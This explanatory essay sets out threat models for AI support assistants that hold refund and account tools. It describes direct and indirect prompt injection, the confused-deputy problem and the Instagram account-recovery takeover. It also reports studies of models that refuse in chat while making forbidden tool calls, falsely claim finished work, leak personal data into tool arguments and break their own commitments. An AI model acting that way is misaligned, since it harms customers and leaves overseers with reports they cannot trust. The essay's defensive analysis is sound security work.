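# Threat models for AI assistants that hold privileged tools behind a chat window

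## What the system consists of and where its power lies

A support assistant is a chat program on a company's website or app that answers customers' questions. Older ones matched keywords to stock replies. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, and some companies connect that model to the systems that hold orders, payments and accounts. The assistant can then move money or change who controls an account, though customers still see a help desk. A threat model for such a system is a structured description of what needs protection, who might attack it, by which paths, and what stops them.

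Security practitioners rank this kind of risk high. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, uses the term "Excessive Agency" for models with more power to act than is safe. OWASP (2026) ranked it third in the list released this summer. In a press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. Bargury is not a neutral source, but the 2026 list is also the first that OWASP's contributors tested against a large body of incident data.

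### One refund, step by step

A fictional online lamp shop has an assistant with five tools. The assistant is the whole deployed system, which consists of the model, its instructions, the surrounding software and the tools. A tool is a function that the model can call through the surrounding software. A tool is privileged if it can do something the person chatting could not do directly, or if it changes accounts, money or access rights.

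| Tool | What it does | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| search_help | Finds articles in the public help pages | No |
| get_order | Returns the contents, delivery address and status of an order | Yes, because it can read any customer's order |
| issue_refund | Sends money back for an order | Yes |
| change_email | Replaces the email address on an account | Yes |
| send_reset_link | Sends a password-reset link to the address on an account | Yes, above all after change_email |

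Judging each tool separately understates what the set can do, as the last two show. On its own, send_reset_link does little more than the "forgot password" button on most login pages, since the link goes to the account's owner. But if change_email runs first, the link goes to whoever controls the new address, and that person can take over the account. Account takeover is also the harm in the Instagram cases discussed below under identity checks.

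A customer, Maya, receives a broken lamp. She logs in, opens the chat, gives her order number, 4417, and asks for her $38 back.

Maya's message goes first to the orchestrator, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and executes its tool calls. The orchestrator combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation and her new message, in that order, into one long text that also includes descriptions of the five tools. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions in ordinary language, such as "be courteous; offer refunds for damage within thirty days". According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the software inserts the tool descriptions into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training, and the developer pays for them as input.

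The model continues this text. It could write a reply to Maya, but here it writes a tool call, a structured request that names get_order and gives 4417 as the argument. Nothing has happened to any order yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, another developer guide, states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

The orchestrator reads the call, finds the matching function in the shop's code and runs it. The function gets into the order database by presenting a credential, a secret or token that lets a tool act on another system. The database returns the record: one lamp, $38, delivered on Tuesday. The orchestrator adds that record to the long text and sends all of it to the model again.

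This time the model outputs a call to issue_refund for $38 on order 4417. The orchestrator sends the request to the payment company under the shop's credential, the payment company moves the money, and the confirmation goes into the text too. On the third pass, the model tells Maya that her refund is on its way. She sees one reply, but producing it took three passes through the model and two tool calls, and the loop could have continued for as long as the model kept calling tools. A single pass can also contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes it will.

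Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the shop's software receives only a record of what ran and what came back. The model still only proposes these tool calls and does not execute them.

The model receives descriptions of tools and the results they return, but never the code behind them or, in a sound design, the credentials. The function and its credential provide the power to refund, while the model's output determines when that power is used and on what. The model's proposed refund is a small piece of structured data, so a defender can use ordinary code to inspect it and refuse it before it is carried out.

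However, code that checks the wrong property helps little. OpenAI recommends a "strict" setting that makes tool calls match the declared format, so that an amount is a number and no required field is missing, but a call to refund a stranger's order would still pass this check.

### Why a rule in the system prompt is not an access check

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Maya authenticated when she logged in, whereas typing "this is Maya" into the chat is only a claim. Authorization determines whether that person may have a particular action performed on a particular object, so deciding whether Maya may have order 4417 refunded requires both her identity and the order. The shop's credential proves to the payment company only that the request comes from the shop, whichever customer is in the chat, so it can't establish who the customer is or whether she may have the refund.

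A developer in a hurry might handle authorization with a line in the system prompt, such as "Only refund orders that belong to the customer you are talking to." Models mostly follow such instructions, which is good enough for setting the tone or deciding when to suggest a replacement. But the line is only input to the model, in the same text as everything the customer types. An access check is code that compares the customer number on the login session with the customer number on the order. The same two numbers always give the same result, whatever anyone writes in the chat.

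A rule that mostly holds is also poor protection against an attacker who can try again. If it fails on one hostile attempt in a hundred and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Ordinary customers would hardly ever see the rule fail.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry on attackers who get a model to reveal its hidden instructions, makes the same argument. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. For OWASP, the fundamental problem is that the application relies on the model to enforce permissions, when such checks have to be deterministic and auditable. The disclosure of the limit to a customer is a smaller problem. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the corresponding entry in the 2026 edition as "Hidden context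 exposure".

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends putting authorization in the downstream systems and having them validate every request that arrives through a tool. Google gives app developers the same advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, which calls for each backend service behind a model-triggered function to do its own authentication, authorization and input validation.

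One partial measure comes from a list of reliability tips in an OpenAI guide. If the application already knows the order number, for example because the customer picked the order from a menu, code should supply it, and the refund tool should not take it as an argument. The guide suggests this to reduce model errors, but it also improves security if the menu showed only the customer's own orders. The model then cannot specify a stranger's order, because the tool call has no field for an order number.

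### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person chatting sends text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. In the shop, a customer does this with a message that gets the model to call issue_refund for a lamp well outside the thirty-day refund window.

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content the model reads, such as a review, an email or a tool result. The attacker does not need to open the chat. They could write the instructions in an order's gift message, which get_order adds to the assembled text.

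Both work because nothing in the assembled text enforces a separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. They predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, and any distinction they make between an instruction and a quotation is a learned tendency. Software does label the parts of a conversation by speaker, but research discussed on the blog of Willison, a programmer who writes about these attacks, suggests that models identify the speaker partly by writing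 style.

Jailbreaking is the attempt to get a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. Sources disagree on how it relates to prompt injection. Willison (2024) insists that they are different, defining prompt injection as an attack on applications that join trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the filters inside the model. An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, while OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats it as one form of injection.

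For the shop, Willison's distinction is the more useful one. No model maker trains a model to refuse refunds. A refund becomes theft only because of who ordered it, and the model's safety training has no information about that. An assistant could therefore resist every known jailbreak and still issue fraudulent refunds. The damage depends on what the model connects to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

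### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Computer security specialists called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. Customers weren't supposed to write to that directory, so the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

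The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write to files in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy then looked for the bug and could not find one. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to use them. The programmers wrote the output code before SYSX existed, so they could not have made it refuse names there, and some people might have legitimate access to that directory. Banning the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and somebody would have to extend the ban for each new one. The code became wrong only when the engineers granted the license,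 and to notice this they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the license from Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program like this, which has more authority than its caller and is led to use that authority for the caller. The shop assistant has the same arrangement of authority.

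| At Tymshare | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The customer running the compiler | The person in the chat |
| The compiler | The model and the orchestrator together |
| The file name the customer supplied | An order number or email address typed into the chat |
| The customer's own authority over files | What the customer's login entitles them to |
| The home files license | The shop's credentials for orders, payments and accounts |
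| STAT, the file the license was for | The refunds and changes the shop meant to allow |
| BILL | Other customers' orders and accounts |
| The operating system, which checked only the compiler's license | The payment and account systems, which check only the shop's credential |

The compiler in Hardy's story worked as documented, on a file name that gave no grounds for suspicion, and nobody deceived it. The shop's assistant can fail in the same way without prompt injection. If someone types a stranger's order number, a model that is working correctly calls get_order, and the database returns the stranger's address. The flaw also appears at the same point as in Hardy's story, when the program gains a new power. An assistant that was safe with only search_help becomes unsafe when a developer adds change_email, even though its system prompt has not changed.

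Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or state whether it was acting on the customer's authority or its own. This worked for the compiler, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to give a program the object and the permission to use it as a single item, an approach known as capability-based security.

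Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which could only be wrong about which file to write, a model also selects the action, and any text it reads can influence that choice. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, but that with a model developers can only reduce the likelihood and the harm of confusion. That seems right about the model, but the part of the problem that Hardy described is still worth fixing. If the shop's systems check every call against Maya's own permissions, nobody can reach a stranger's order through her chat. Hardy's remedy does not prevent misuse within those permissions, such as a planted instruction that changes the email address on her own account.

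Anyone examining such an assistant has four questions to answer. The first is who is making the request. Maya's login identifies her when she requests a refund, but send_reset_link exists for people who cannot log in. The second is what text influenced the decision. By the third pass, the model's input included an order record, and a stranger may have written parts of it. The third is what the tool's credential allows it to do. If the payment key allows refunds of any size on any order, all of those refunds are at stake, whatever instructions the system prompt contains. The fourth is who can stop the action. The orchestrator can stop it before execution, and so can a person if the design leaves time for someone to intervene. Afterwards, whether it can be reversed depends on the action. The shop may recover a mistaken refund, but a changed email address cuts off the customer who would have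 reported the problem.

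## When the assistant's words and its actions diverge

A customer such as Maya sees the assistant's replies but not its tool calls. The same model writes both, but nothing in the software forces them to agree. They can diverge in four ways. The table gives an example of each from the lamp shop, which in these examples also has a tool that books a courier.

| Divergence | What the customer reads | What the system does or could do |
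|---|---|---|
| Hidden powers | "I can help with questions about your lamp." | It has tools that issue refunds and replace email addresses |
| Refusal with a call | "Sorry, I can't discuss another customer's order." | It has already run get_order on that order |
| False report | "Done, your refund is on its way." | It never called issue_refund, or refunded a different order |
| Leaking arguments | "A courier will collect the lamp on Friday." | The booking sent to the courier also contains her date of birth |

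An engineer can find the assistant's hidden powers before anyone opens a chat, because they come from how the shop built it. Other problems arise in particular conversations, such as when the assistant refuses a request but makes the tool call anyway, falsely reports what it did, or leaks information in a call's arguments. Finding these requires comparing its replies with a record of its tool calls.

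### Powers that a help role hides

This concealment can be unintentional. A developer can give the assistant a change_email tool without updating its greeting, which still offers help with questions about lamps. Customers will still think the assistant is just a help desk, and so will a manager who reads a sample of chats to judge how risky it is.

Asking the assistant what it can do would give the manager a poor inventory. The answer may well list the tools, since their descriptions are in the model's input, but the system prompt may restrict the conversation to lamps, and the model has no information about the credentials. If the description of issue_refund mentions only damaged lamps but the payment key allows any refund, even an accurate summary of the model's input understates what the assistant can do.

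Models also claim abilities they lack. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that nothing in an assistant's tools or software can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and the like to four fairly small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), cast as either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional utility company. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have finished an action in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also served as the judge.

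Asking an assistant about its future conduct works no better. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models made a strong commitment in every run to follow the rules, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models made this commitment every time, an operator could not use it to tell which runs would break the rules.

The tool registry, which lists the functions that the orchestrator will run when the model calls them, is better evidence. If change_email is missing from that list, the model can still write a call to it, but the orchestrator has nothing to run. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) formalizes the difference between a prompt rule and an access check and applies it to the choice of tools, where code can reject every action outside an allowed list, whatever the model proposes. The argument doesn't depend on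 the paper's experiments, which used only two very small models.

The registry alone is not enough, because one entry can cover many actions, such as running any database query. The manager also needs each credential's permissions, which set the outer limit of what the tool can do, and the function's code, which may narrow that limit.

Customers can't see any of this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is a study of user-reported failures in agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools repeatedly. It puts 3.1% of the reports in a category for agents that misrepresented their own tools or capabilities, such as whether they could send an email. The reports come from people who had noticed a problem, so they are weak evidence of what users in general believe an assistant can access. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people which records they think an assistant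 can read and what it can change, then compare the answers with the registry.

### Refusals accompanied by a forbidden call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether a refusal in the chat is evidence that the assistant did nothing. The study gave six models that were current in February 2026 simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure operations. In each field, seven scenarios asked for something forbidden. Five used known attack techniques, such as having the model play a character without rules, and two simply made the request.

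Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt instructed the model to use its tools to help with the request. The safety prompt added instructions to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool and to explain any refusal. The third prompt added an instruction to always call the relevant tools first. Including repeats, other variations and some legitimate requests as controls, there were 17,420 usable runs.

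Ordinary code scored each run by comparing every tool call with the forbidden actions for that field, then searching the final reply for refusal phrases and for personal data the researchers had planted in the tool results. A run counted as a GAP case if the model attempted a forbidden call and its final reply contained a refusal and none of the planted data. In one such case, the model cited data protection protocols in its reply but called tools to query clinical records and export a document.

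| Model | GAP cases, neutral prompt | GAP cases, safety prompt | GAP cases, tool-encouraging prompt | Forbidden call with planted data in the reply, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 7% | 28% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 5% | 8% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 7% | 1% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8% | 6% | 9% | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7% | 4% | 8% | 57% |

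These are shares of all the runs that asked for something forbidden. Someone reading transcripts would care more about the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call, which is higher. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 gave 266 refusals that contained no planted data, and 211 of them (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the safety prompt, the six models ranged from 1.0% to 31.3%. Models more often made the forbidden call and put the data in the reply, as the last column of the table shows, but a reader of the chat can at least see that failure.

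The scoring weakens the result somewhat because it used the last reply, which the model wrote after all its tool calls. Some GAP cases may therefore be runs in which the model fetched records and then declined to pass them on, which is better than disclosing them. With a tool like issue_refund, declining afterwards makes no difference because the model has already sent the money.

The ranking of models should also be interpreted carefully. Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs under the neutral prompt, which counts as safe but would make a support assistant useless. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, partly because any call to a data tool counted as forbidden in four of the six fields. The tools returned everything without checking permissions, so the study measures what models attempt, some of which a well-built system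 would block.

Later studies found the same divergence, at rates that vary a lot with how it is defined. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page. When the models called it for a harmful request, 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so the refusal was less likely to be a reaction to the fetched data. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs, matching harmful requests that five open-weight models had refused in plain chat with similar requests made with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests made with tools led to an unsafe call, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than two much smaller ones. These requests also named specific tools, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

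*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate. Across 30 models and five languages, models refused or raised an ethical objection while also making a harmful call in 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call. A language model labeled these cases, and when one of the researchers checked a small sample by hand, only two thirds of the cases with this label had been labeled correctly.

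There is also evidence that measurement errors can produce such gaps. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. When a program extracted the decisions from free prose, two models appeared to contradict themselves 26.4% and 22.0% of the time. When the models put their decisions in a marked field, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Cartagena and Teixeira also relied on matching phrases in prose, so their rates could have the same problem. However, a language model that rechecked a subset of their runs agreed with the phrase matching 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the phrase matching had missed a refusal, so their rates are more likely too low than too high.

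### Reports of work that did not happen

When a support assistant falsely reports that a refund is done, the customer stops pursuing it and can lose the money. In a similar case from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop, and the researchers forged the network's success message. The model submitted the return, received the forged message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Of the six agents that worked from text, four declared completion in nearly every run where the researchers interfered, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The researchers made the tasks hard on purpose, so these rates will not apply to ordinary refunds.

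Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review folders of documents or code, and used tool-call records to check which files each model had opened. Even though a single distinctive line from a file counted as opening it, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. Among those incomplete reviews, 52.8% of the final reports claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that had opened every file.

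Models mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in 65.9% of them. It would have ranked among the most honest models on a test that looked only for false statements.

Sometimes the agent does real work but not the work it was asked for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The user's open review request still pointed at the old code. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In the lamp shop, the equivalent is a real refund from the payment company on another customer's order.

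This evidence comes from coding, document review and web browsing, and customer support may differ. Users do complain about the same problem, though, and 10.3% of the reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* described an agent that gave an inaccurate account of its own actions. For refunds, the shop can have the orchestrator show Maya the payment company's confirmation, with the amount and order number, instead of relying on the model's account.

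### Data that leaves inside an ordinary call

A tool call can be right for the task and still include data that should not be shared. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a "context adversary", an attacker who can influence some of the text the model reads for its task, such as a vendor's instructions or a compliance checklist, but cannot touch the software, the tools or the model. The model already has a customer's details for a good reason. The attacker's text lists some of those details as mandatory, and the model copies them into an otherwise valid call. Unlike most indirect prompt injection, this leaves the task unchanged, so the customer gets what she asked for and has no reason to investigate.

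The experiment used invented customers, each with an age, a gender, an income bracket and an occupation. The model had to prepare a product offer by filling in a call with fields for all four. The researchers varied the pressure over six levels, from blank fields with no memo to a memo in which a "compliance lead" overrides the privacy rules, and the privacy rules over four levels. They ran each of the 24 combinations once on each of five DeepSeek and Claude models.

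At least one protected value appeared in the call in 60 of the 120 sessions, and those calls contained an average of 3.25 of the four values. Stricter rules reduced the number of sessions with a leak from 20 of 30 with no visible rule to 18 with a general instruction to minimize data, 14 with an explicit ban on the four fields, and 8 with a ban that also took precedence over any memo. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

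The rates for single models run from 20.8% to 75.0%, but each rests on 24 sessions. The lowest, for Claude Haiku 4.5, is misleadingly low because the software recovered a usable call from only 14 of its 24 responses, and the other ten could not count as leaks. Five leaks in 14 calls would be 36%. A bigger limitation is that Dong and colleagues do not break the leaks down by level of pressure. Models might have filled in the fields simply because the fields were there, in which case the attacker's memo had little effect and a badly designed form is most of the problem. The study also captured the calls locally and sent nothing, so it shows what models propose rather than completed theft.

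Reading the replies would not have caught these leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and none of their responses in those sessions contained the phrases the researchers chose as signs that a model was making an exception to the rules.

Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that inspects a tool call's arguments before the tool runs. It records where each protected value came from and which purposes, destinations and fields it is allowed for, and it blocks any call that uses the value elsewhere. They tested it by replaying calls based on 12 of their sessions. In one test the monitor stopped all 12 prohibited calls, and in another it stopped nine prohibited calls and let three permitted ones through. This confirms that the code works as designed, but how well it would handle new calls is unknown. It recognizes only exact copies and a few registered conversions, so a paraphrase would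 get past it. For the courier booking, a simpler option is for the lamp shop to keep Maya's date of birth out of the model's input.

### How much better models would help

Some evidence suggests that these are faults of immature models and that better training will remove them. GPT-6.1 Sol made far fewer empty promises than the small models did. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 written refusals, without any tool calls. In three of the models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points while ordinary tool use survived. In the other four, the training also damaged ordinary tool use. The researchers ran the training only once per model.

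Other gains came from changing the instructions and software around an unchanged model. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in their default setup. When the researchers added a separate safety-reasoning step and let the models select refusal as an action, both refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed nearly all harmless ones. In the study by Bonás and colleagues, adding ethical instructions to the system prompt cut harmful actions from 13.64% of cases to 2.76%.

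The case for waiting is weakest on false reports. Smyth and colleagues tested recent models from the leading companies, and all of them gave misleading accounts of most of the reviews they left incomplete. GPT-6.1 Sol also still made some promises without calling the tool needed to keep them. Gupta and colleagues found that in four of their five models, an internal signal associated with refusing was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tools.

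Training also cannot fix a divergence caused by configuration. A well-behaved model that follows an instruction to talk only about lamps will not mention change_email in its greeting. If the shop's refund function returns "success" before the payment company has accepted the refund, a model that reports the result honestly will mislead Maya. In the 20 leaks that occurred with no visible privacy rule, the models did not break any instruction.

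Even when the fault lies in the model, configuration can limit the damage. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira used ordinary code to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without this code, though the study could have missed a change smaller than about ten percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to planted data in the reply fell for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points.

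## Identity checks behind the chat window and two cases where they failed

Code can refuse a forbidden tool call only if it has the user's correct identity. If a stranger gets Maya's customer number attached to the chat, the lamp shop's access check will work correctly and still allow the refund, because the number matches the one on her order.

### Four ways to tie a chat to an account

The usual method is a login session. When Maya logs in, the shop's server gives her browser a long random value and records that it belongs to customer 2093. Her browser returns the value with each chat message, and the orchestrator uses it to look up her customer number, so nothing she types in the chat changes the result.

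Some shops rent the chat window from another company, whose servers cannot read the shop's login records. The shop can send that company a signed token, a short statement such as "customer 2093, valid until 3:15" with a signature computed from a secret key. The chat company checks the signature and rejects the token if anyone has altered the statement.

Customers may also write from a messaging app. The app's operator can confirm that a message came from a particular app account, but it does not know which lamp shop customer owns that account. The shop has to link the two, for instance by having Maya log in to the shop once from inside the app. Every later message is only as trustworthy as that step. If the shop creates the link because somebody in the app gave Maya's email address, it has not verified that the person is Maya.

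The weakest basis for an identity check is facts stated in the chat, such as a name, an order number or a date of birth. These identify an account, but show only that the person typing knows them. Maya's name and order number are on the box she put out with the recycling, and the shops she has used have her email address. Even software that matches the answers to the database perfectly cannot distinguish Maya from someone who has read the box.

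| Basis for the link | What the shop relies on | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Login session | Its own record of the login | Maya's password, or the value stored in her browser |
| Signed token | A signature that only the shop's key can produce | The key, or a token that has not expired |
| Linked external identity | The messaging company, and the step that created the link | Maya's account in the app, or a way to create a false link |
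| Facts stated in the chat | Nobody else knowing them | The facts |

The orchestrator also has to pass the customer number from the session to the tool in code. If the tool takes the number from the model's text instead, the number is again only a claim made in the chat.

### Why account recovery is the hard case

Someone who has forgotten her password has no login session, so the two strongest methods won't work for her. If Maya can still read her email, an ordinary reset link sent to the address on file solves the problem.

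A rule that sends links only to the address on file doesn't help her if she has also lost the email account, and it protects the thief if a thief has already replaced the address. A company that wants to help people in either situation has to accept some other evidence. The honest owner and the impostor will both ask the company to use a new address because the old one no longer works, so the company can't tell them apart by the request alone.

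Evidence of identity is useful when the owner can produce it much more often than an impostor can. A recovery code that Maya printed when she opened the account is good evidence, and so is a phone number she registered long ago, provided she still controls it. Location is poor evidence because an impostor can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to connect from somewhere else. Suppose that 95% of owners connect from near their home and that 90% of impostors can appear to. A matching location then multiplies the odds that the person is the owner by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them.

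Companies are still under pressure to be lenient. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by a security journalist, quotes a blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system. Some users have sued over hacked accounts. Sara Isgur filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Instagram's owner, Meta, in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge dismissed a group of Facebook users' claims that Meta had failed to protect their accounts. He found that they had not identified any promise in the terms of service that Meta had broken, but he let them try again.

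### Meta's recovery tool for Instagram

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) recounts that Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025 and promised "faster and simpler" account recovery. The announcement also said, "Our systems recognize the device you usually use and familiar locations better than ever." In March 2026 Meta said it was extending AI support, which could reset passwords, to all accounts on both services, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report on the hacks that followed.

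Krebs on Security describes the attack based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear in or near the target's home town, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. He then told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him set a new password. He did not need the owner's password, access to her email or malware.

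The targeted Instagram accounts included those of the Obama White House (unused since 2017), the cosmetics chain Sephora and the senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Other attackers were after money. Short usernames from Instagram's early days sell for thousands of dollars on underground markets, and people were advertising apparently stolen ones on the Telegram channels where the method spread.

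Meta gave its own explanation in letters to state attorneys general on June 5. In the letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta calls the tool "High Touch Support" and describes it as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. A user could ask it to email a reset link. The system was supposed to verify that the address the user gave matched the one on the account, but it did not do this properly and sent links to addresses unconnected with the account.

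In the video, the assistant attaches a new address to the account, as change_email does in the lamp shop. Meta's letter mentions only a reset link that went to the wrong place, not a change to the account's address. This difference matters because a shop that removed change_email after reading the press reports would still be exposed if send_reset_link accepted any address the customer typed.

### How many accounts, and where

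Meta reported a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, in its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The entry dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. The breach may have begun earlier, since Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March, according to a 404 Media report cited by Engadget.

Meta calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound. It counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had likely entered. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. Some of the people who reset a password and then logged in may have been the rightful owners using the tool as intended, and Meta could not fully separate them from the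 thieves. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total of 20,225, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* and The Decoder both reported that figure as a minimum, writing "at least" 20,225 people.

It is unclear whether the total of 20,225 covers the United States or the world. Maine's form asks for a total "including residents" without mentioning a country. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a U.S. total, but Meta's entry neither supports that reading nor rules it out.

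The state counts give a rough check on whether the total in the filing is worldwide. Maine has about 1.4 million inhabitants and Nebraska about 2 million, so their 67 affected users amount to about 20 per million people. At that rate, the United States, with 340 million people, would have roughly 6,700 affected users, a third of the total. The total therefore seems somewhat more likely to include other countries than to cover only the United States. But two small states are weak evidence, and the thieves preferred short usernames, whose owners may be concentrated in places like California and New York.

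### A missing check or a fooled model

Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the failure to match the addresses came from "a bug in a separate code path". Much of the press, however, said that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, classed the incident as prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

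This was direct prompt injection only if the attacker's text made the model depart from Meta's instructions. Those instructions are not public, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether that happened. But the request in the video was short and plain, with no role-play, fake system message or attempt to override a rule. The attacker lied about who he was and asked for something the tool existed to provide. If Meta had told the model to help locked-out users receive a reset link at an address they could read, the model was following its instructions.

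The Instagram failure looks more like the one at Tymshare, where the compiler overwrote the billing file because a customer supplied its name. High Touch Support had the authority to start a reset on any Instagram account, but the person in the chat did not. He supplied an email address, and the system used its own authority to send a working link there. On this reading, Meta's diagnosis identifies the missing check, and the confused deputy problem explains why the system needed it.

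What engineers do next depends on their diagnosis. If they conclude that someone talked the model into it, they will train the model to be more suspicious, add warnings to the system prompt or filter incoming messages. These measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. If they conclude that a comparison was missing, they will have code compare the two addresses before any link goes out, however persuasive the message. Meta promised the second kind of fix, writing that before relaunching the tool it would repair the authentication check at the "recovery entry point" so that it verifies addresses before any reset begins.

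The confused-deputy reading requires more than a strict comparison of addresses, which turns away owners who have lost their old address. Those owners are one of the main reasons to offer assisted recovery, and someone will eventually want an exception for them. Engineers who see the problem as one missing line of code might grant it on weak evidence such as location. If they saw the tool as a deputy, they would treat the person in the chat as a stranger with no authority over the account, and give the tool no power to change the address, until that person produced evidence that an impostor could not.

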